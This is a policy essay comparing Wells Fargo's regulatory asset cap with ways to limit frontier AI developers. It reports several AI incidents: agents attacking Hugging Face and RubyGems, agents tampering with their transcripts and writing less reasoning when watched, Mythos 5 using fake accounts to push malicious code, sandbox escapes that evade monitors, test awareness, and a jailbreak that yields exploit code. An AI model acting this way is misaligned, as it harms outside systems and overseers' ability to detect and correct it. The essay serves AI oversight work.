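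Warren and Representative Maxine Waters objected to the removal of the cap in a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats. They cited more recent trouble, including a $35 million fine over the bank's treatment of investment clients, and asked for the evidence behind the decision. Outside reviews are reliable only if the reviewers see the relevant records, and the Democratic staff had found that Wells Fargo withheld documents from the consultant who evaluated its sales practices after 2016.

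Better evidence may come from TD Bank. In October 2024, after money-laundering investigations, the OCC capped the assets of TD's US retail operations at $434 billion. If TD fixes its problems sooner than banks with similar problems and no cap, the case for caps will be stronger.

### Four possible limits for an AI developer

An AI developer's balance sheet does not grow in step with its risks, so a regulator would have to limit something else. Because no developer has yet faced a growth cap like Wells Fargo's, any conclusion about how one would work is an inference from the bank's case.

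An overseer could limit the number of operations a developer uses to train models, and check the developer's reports against chip inventories, cloud bills and electricity use. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and data centres provide one. The developer could still evade the limit by renting chips abroad through another company or labelling training as research. If the limit applied to each training run, the developer could split one large run into several, so the overseer would have to count all the operations used to train a model.

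A fixed compute cap would also weaken over time. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. After seven years, a developer could stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed 128 times as much computing power at the start. Wells Fargo's cap was fixed in dollars, so it became tighter as prices rose. A compute cap could also block repairs, since correcting unwanted behavior in a model usually takes more training. The overseer could allow extra computing power for repairs, but a developer might also use it to make the model more capable.

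A ban on releasing new models would be the easiest limit to check, because customers can see what is on sale. A developer might respond by calling a new model an update, or by adding better tools to an old one. The ban would need an exception for security fixes, and somebody would have to test each fix to confirm that it was not a new model. The larger problem is that a developer could keep using unreleased models internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack had never been released, so a release ban would not have covered it.

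A cap on **customers** is closest to the asset cap, since existing customers would keep their service and the company would lose only growth. The overseer would do better to limit total paid use, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and compare it with audited revenue than to count accounts. Under a limit on accounts, the developer could sell through resellers, or drop free users and keep companies that pay thousands of times more, much as Wells Fargo chose which deposits to give up. A limit on paid use would leave safety repairs almost unaffected. It would also put pressure on a company like OpenAI, which has just made near-term revenue its main measure of success. But it would not contain a dangerous model that the developer uses itself.

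A limit on how many copies of its newest models a developer could run internally at once, or on which systems they could reach, would address the danger most directly. It would also be the hardest limit to verify, because the evidence is in the developer's own logs. Staff could run the same model under another name, and METR has found agents altering their own transcripts. The overseer would need records from the data centre that neither staff nor agents could edit.

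Safety researchers need the newest models too, both to study them and to test fixes. An exception for all testing could be unsafe, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. It would be safer to exempt any work done in a closed environment that the overseer has checked. A total shutdown can also hinder investigations. METR could not question the main model involved in the hack after OpenAI had deactivated it.

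For a company that keeps missing deadlines, a limit on paid use looks like the best substitute for the asset cap. It is fairly easy to measure and barely interferes with repairs. If a particular model is dangerous now, pressure on revenue works too slowly, so the overseer has to restrict the model itself.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The US government restricted specific AI models twice in June 2026, although it had no supervisor or law designed for the purpose. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a few partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

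The order cited national security. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details, and that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

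According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. This is the company's own evidence, but anyone with access to those models could check it.

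The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed about 100 companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

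By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The restriction therefore produced a repair within three weeks. The value of that repair depends on how serious the flaw was, and Anthropic maintains that the technique only allowed routine defensive work.

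OpenAI's case was less formal. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 before release, the first such request to an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The stated reason was again security. On 26 June OpenAI offered the model to about 20 organisations, which the government first had to clear (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

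OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions while the government did more testing. The company then announced a general release for 9 July. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that companies needed no permission and that all the testing was voluntary.

Both restrictions were much shorter than Wells Fargo's, but neither had published conditions for ending it. Wells Fargo, its shareholders and its critics could all read what the bank had to do. Anthropic had to work out what would satisfy the Commerce Department, while OpenAI was waiting for a permission that did not officially exist. The public can't tell whether Fable 5 came back because it had become safer, because the government had overestimated the danger, or because both sides wanted the dispute to end.

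Parties can still disagree about published conditions. Wells Fargo and the Federal Reserve took months to agree on what "adopt and implement" meant, but both had signed the text, and Wells Fargo had given up its right to challenge the order in court. The Commerce Department, by contrast, relied on export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reason to doubt that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the model. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

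### Rivals, users and arbitrary officials

A cap on one company helps its competitors, which is partly why it puts pressure on management. The deposits Wells Fargo lost went to other regulated banks, with little obvious harm to the public. A capped AI developer's customers might move to a developer with weaker safeguards, possibly one abroad. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled a strong new model, Sacks said America was "tying itself in knots", Claims Journal reported. Restrictions lasting a few weeks can hardly explain a model that takes months to build, but a seven-year cap on an American developer could substantially help its foreign competitors. An overseer can reduce the problem by applying the same triggers to every developer within its jurisdiction, but it can do little about those outside it.

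Restrictions also harm users who did nothing to cause them. Anthropic said Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people, and they lost it within hours. A growth cap does less harm because existing customers keep their service, but Wells Fargo's small-business clients still had trouble getting loans in the pandemic. The Federal Reserve made an exception, but too late to help most of them in the first round of loans. An AI overseer should decide in advance which users to exempt from a cap, such as hospitals and people defending computer networks, and how quickly it will answer other requests for exemption.

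The most serious objection is the danger of arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein calls the Fable letter "standardless" and notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restriction. Outsiders had no published standard for judging whether the restriction was an honest response to a frightening report.

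Defenders of blunt limits can reply that officials sometimes have to act before they fully understand a danger. The OCC waited years to be sure about Wells Fargo, and the delay harmed customers. This is a good argument for a short emergency power, but not for keeping the reasons secret after the first few days, except for technical details that would help an attacker.

Too much leniency can also be arbitrary. A supervisor who is friendly with a company may never use even a strong legal power against it. Wills's proposal to let supervisors delay deployments would need rules for when they must act, as well as when they may, and so would any order that California wins in its suit against OpenAI.

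### When to impose a limit and when to lift it

An overseer should base a growth cap on how a company has handled known problems, because a single bad incident can happen at a well-run developer. One reasonable trigger would be a second missed deadline for correcting a serious weakness that the overseer has described in writing. Another would be proof that managers gave the overseer false information or withheld records it was entitled to see. OpenAI's undisclosed losses of control, if California's figures are right, would not justify a cap unless a rule had required the company to report them.

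A trigger based on deadlines would have suited Wells Fargo, because examiners would not have had to understand the sales problem before acting. But examiners could have avoided the trigger by extending the deadline, as they did with the complaints system. An official outside the examination team should therefore have to approve any extension and disclose publicly that it was granted.

Emergency restrictions on a model need a different test. The overseer should have evidence that the model gives people or agents a dangerous ability they could not easily get elsewhere, or that the developer has lost control of it. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to find and use. A government could adapt this scale, as long as the companies did not choose the scorers.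 A restriction should lapse after perhaps two weeks unless the overseer publishes its reasons and an independent panel or a court agrees to extend it. The company's safety staff should keep access throughout, whatever their nationality. The Commerce Department's order initially shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed for the repair.

The order imposing a growth cap should set out the conditions for lifting it from the start, as the Wells Fargo order did, but in testable terms. A requirement to "adopt and implement an incident system" would lead to another long argument about whether the company had complied. A better condition would be that outside testers plant 50 realistic incidents across the company and the system detects at least 45 within a day. The overseer should choose the testers, receive their full results and check a sample itself.

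An AI overseer should also lift the cap in steps. Wells Fargo got no relief for partial repairs, and the Federal Reserve took about eight months to decide after it received the outside review. At an average of $5 billion a year in lost profit, that wait may have cost the bank over $3 billion. An AI overseer could let paid use grow by a tenth for each condition met and promise a decision within 60 days of receiving the evidence. If it missed that deadline, it would have to publish the reason. The cap should not expire automatically, because a company could then wait for it to end instead of meeting the conditions.

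## Where the comparison between a bank and an AI developer fails

Bad comparisons have misled bank supervisors before. In another essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Michael Hsu recalls that markets and regulators once treated all AAA-rated securities as low risk because they seemed "close enough" to each other, a mistake that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. He was warning supervisors not to force AI into frameworks that suit older technology. His warning was about banks that use AI, but anyone who compares a bank with an AI developer could make the same mistake.

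The Wells Fargo case suggests that an AI overseer should combine weak signals, test outside reports, examine incentives, and limit a company that keeps failing to fix its problems. Some of these lessons apply to AI developers better than others.

### Harm that nobody can refund

Most of Wells Fargo's affected customers lost little, and the bank could pay them back. The AI harms that people fear most may be irreversible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as a still hypothetical state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results.

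Waiting for a pattern is dangerous when any single incident could be irreversible. Suppose a fault in a model causes small incidents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into a catastrophe. An overseer who waits for 40 incidents accepts about a 4% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 0.3% for one who acts after three. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. But 40 more accounts with fees would have cost Wells Fargo about $1,300 in refunds, so the OCC's delay did far less harm than a similar delay might do in AI.

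This weakens the case for relying on combined weak signals as the main alarm, because statistical proof may come too late. The institute proposes borrowing "indications and warning" from intelligence agencies, whose analysts decide in advance which signs would precede an attack and then watch for them. An AI overseer could similarly decide in advance that one agent copying itself outside the company's systems is enough reason to stop a test.

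A long clean record may not be very reassuring either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger. The next model could then be dangerous in ways that the last one's small failures did not suggest.

The possibility of sudden harm strengthens the case for short emergency restrictions. It also gives overseers more reason to examine incentives, which they can do before anything has gone wrong. But some problems at AI developers will still build up slowly, such as when a company cuts its safety tests a little with each release, and overseers will have time to look for a pattern in those cases.

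### Clear breaches and disputed thresholds

An examiner who doubted that a customer had wanted a Wells Fargo account could phone the customer and ask, but nobody has an equally easy way to find out whether an AI model is safe.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, shows the difficulty. Expert teams used the model on biological research problems, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days. The estimate for an earlier model was 8.4 days. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what number would have changed it.

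He also rejects Anthropic's decision on another threshold, the one for AI speeding up AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had said that the company's own measures did not show a sustained doubling. METR's range includes values below and above a doubling, so an examiner could not have settled the argument from the estimate.

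Experts also disagree about whether "honeypot" tests, which stage situations that tempt a model to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests models, found this disagreement among the 25 experts it interviewed from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit groups for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

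These differences make some outside reports harder to test. An overseer can check a whistleblower's claim that the company skipped a test, but may never be able to settle a claim that a model is dangerous. This is also a reason to tie a growth cap to missed deadlines rather than to a model's safety.

The contrast with banking is smaller than it looks, though. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer commits about as clear a breach as a banker who opens an account without the customer's permission. Banking also has vague standards, such as the OCC's standard against "excessive" incentive pay.

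### Access that a company can withdraw

A national bank needs an OCC charter and federal deposit insurance, so it can't simply turn examiners away. An AI developer needs neither, and in most places it can refuse an inspector.

Bank examiners don't need a bank's consent to examine it, but UK AISI depends on developers for access to unreleased models. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to the institute for testing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) said this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that it had given similar American organisations access. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported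 a second refusal by Anthropic and said OpenAI might do the same. The institute did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic evidently changed its mind.

An overseer can't combine incident records or compare pay reviews without access to them. This is a reason to give overseers legal powers rather than a flaw in the advice. Until they have those powers, they will depend more on outside reports. For example, *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) notes that independent researchers recently discovered that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May.

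The Wells Fargo case offers little guidance on dealing with a company that refuses to let examiners in. The bank gave examiners access and reassured them, so the case shows how supervision can fail even when examiners have access.

### Models that recognise a test

A Wells Fargo banker could have behaved well while an examiner was in the branch, but the accounts she had opened the month before would still have been on file, and sampling them would not have changed them. Testing an AI model, by contrast, produces the behaviour the inspector wants to measure, and the model may detect the test and behave differently.

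UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the institute ran a pre-release alignment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

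A model can consider this possibility and still behave normally. The figure would also mean less if the model had the same suspicion in most of its ordinary work. Anthropic's own audit is more worrying, because it looked for an effect on what the model did. The online commentator cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of the audit's transcripts, a judge found signs inside Mythos 5.2 that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

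Test awareness could make an inspector's sample understate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of its ordinary tasks, when it never suspects a test, but in only 0.1% of tasks when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its rate of misbehaviour in the tests will be 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 1%, or about 0.14%, which is about a seventh of the rate in ordinary tasks. A larger sample would make the inspector's estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

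She could count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of misbehaviour, she would need about 300 such runs, or about 7,500 runs in total. Even in the runs she counted, the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In a UK AISI test in July, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an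 attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. That seems right, because an inspector who excused the behaviour would be accepting a convenient explanation, much as the OCC's examiners did.

XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test. More tests of the same kind may not settle the disagreement. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception may try to look harmless when it recognises an evaluation, and that more capable models will probably hide this better.

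So test awareness weakens any advice that relies on staged tests. It could even affect the condition for lifting a growth cap, if the company's monitors are AI models that can recognise incidents outside testers have planted. The best remedy is to sample records of the model's work for real users, much as a bank examiner samples old accounts.

Testing a model can also harm outsiders, whereas an examiner's phone call to a bank customer is harmless. After an incident in July, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations, having tightened its controls on internet access and begun to monitor tests as they run.

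### What overseers can learn from the logs

Detailed logs are probably an AI overseer's biggest advantage over a bank supervisor. Much of the pressure on Wells Fargo's bankers came in unrecorded conversations. An AI agent usually leaves a transcript of its actions, and often of its reasoning, and software can search every transcript. Only a handful of companies hold the logs of the most capable models, so one overseer could compare logs across companies.

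Such a search can cover hundreds of millions of transcripts. Anthropic's July review found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

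An inspector sampling at random would have had to draw more than half of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four. The logs therefore strengthen the case for combining weak signals and testing outside reports, as long as the overseer can run her own searches. Anthropic chose what to search for, and it discovered the gap in its first search only because an outside organisation was going to receive the data.

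Even an exhaustive search can miss things. UK AISI checked one of its monitors against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, but still treats the monitor's counts as minimums. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring methods are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

Models are also getting better at evading monitors. UK AISI tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can do. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The version tested had no safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed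 the most complicated actions.

The written reasoning may become less useful too. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. Some of its agents tried to tamper with their own records, although METR found no evidence that any had succeeded in altering their written reasoning.

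Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected. In its earlier study, UK AISI concluded that current methods largely work for today's models, but some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because nobody routinely measures many of these properties. An overseer who wants to use the logs should therefore ask for them soon and track how much the monitors miss.

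### Release dates, salaries and foreign rivals

The OCC's examiners planned their work 6 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 in November. A twelve-week examination that began the day Fable 5.1 came out would have ended in late November, with two newer models already in use. Anthropic's view of the danger also changed quickly. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in hacking tests.

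Each new model may change the normal rate of incidents, which would make patterns harder to find. A company's pay rules and the list of people who can delay a launch probably change more slowly, so an examination of incentives should stay useful longer than one of a single model.

Overseers will also struggle to hire people who can test models. Thomas notes that Congress could let a regulator hire outside the normal civil-service pay scale and charge the industry for the cost, but doubts that it would. The OCC already does both, yet its examiners earn far less than the $1 million a year a good AI engineer can make. This hiring problem weakens an overseer's ability to judge models more than its ability to judge companies. OCC examiners didn't need rare skills to phone ten Wells Fargo customers, and an inspector doesn't need them to ask who requested a delay and what happened to that person's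 pay.

Foreign competition mostly affects growth caps. If an AI developer's growth is capped, its customers, unlike most of a bank's, may switch to a foreign company that no American overseer can inspect, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Thomas would bar cloud companies from offering a foreign model in the United States until the industry body had certified the American version. The supervising agency could keep a register of open-weight models that had passed safety tests. Thomas accepts that determined individuals would get around these rules, but businesses account for most of the use.

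In the long run, Thomas wants each country to test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. Anthropic's refusals to UK AISI suggest that this won't happen soon. Until then, a developer will lose far less business from an inspection of its incident records than from a cap on its growth.

### The case for carrying the lessons over

A good reply to much of this is that the Wells Fargo case shows how organisations fail, whatever they sell. Examiners accepted reassuring answers, different teams held different pieces of the evidence, and deadlines kept slipping. None of these failures depended on the technicalities of banking. An AI developer also has managers, targets and committees, and its overseer will have a plan that is hard to change.

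*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) fits this view. It lists things auditors might check, including dangerous abilities, access controls, the board's oversight, safety committees, the conditions for releasing a model, and who can override them. A bank examiner would need help assessing dangerous abilities, but would already know how to find out whether a safety committee's objections had ever delayed a release.

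Some of the gaps at AI developers seem similar to those at Wells Fargo. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes an analysis that found, in the public record, one named role that can approve the temporary use of a model before an audit is finished, but no named role that can withdraw the model. Someone inside the company may have that job, and an examiner could find out by asking.

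The recent incidents also had ordinary human causes. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner. A wrong setting connected the models to the internet, although their instructions said they had no access. At OpenAI, the people who repaired an outage did not know what colleagues had seen weeks earlier.

This reply is convincing about the people at an AI developer but less so about the models. A company with honest managers and sensible pay could train a model that misbehaves for reasons nobody understands. An investigator can also find a missed deadline or an unread warning before almost any disaster, so these similarities are weaker evidence than they seem.

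The organisational comparison is also weak when a developer uses its own models to check its models. Banks usually have three layers of control: the business itself, an independent risk team and the internal auditors. Hsu doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply this arrangement when AI does some of the work. At Anthropic, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts of Claude models. Wells Fargo's controls were weak, but its auditors and bankers were different people, whereas a model might miss the kind of misconduct that it would commit itself.
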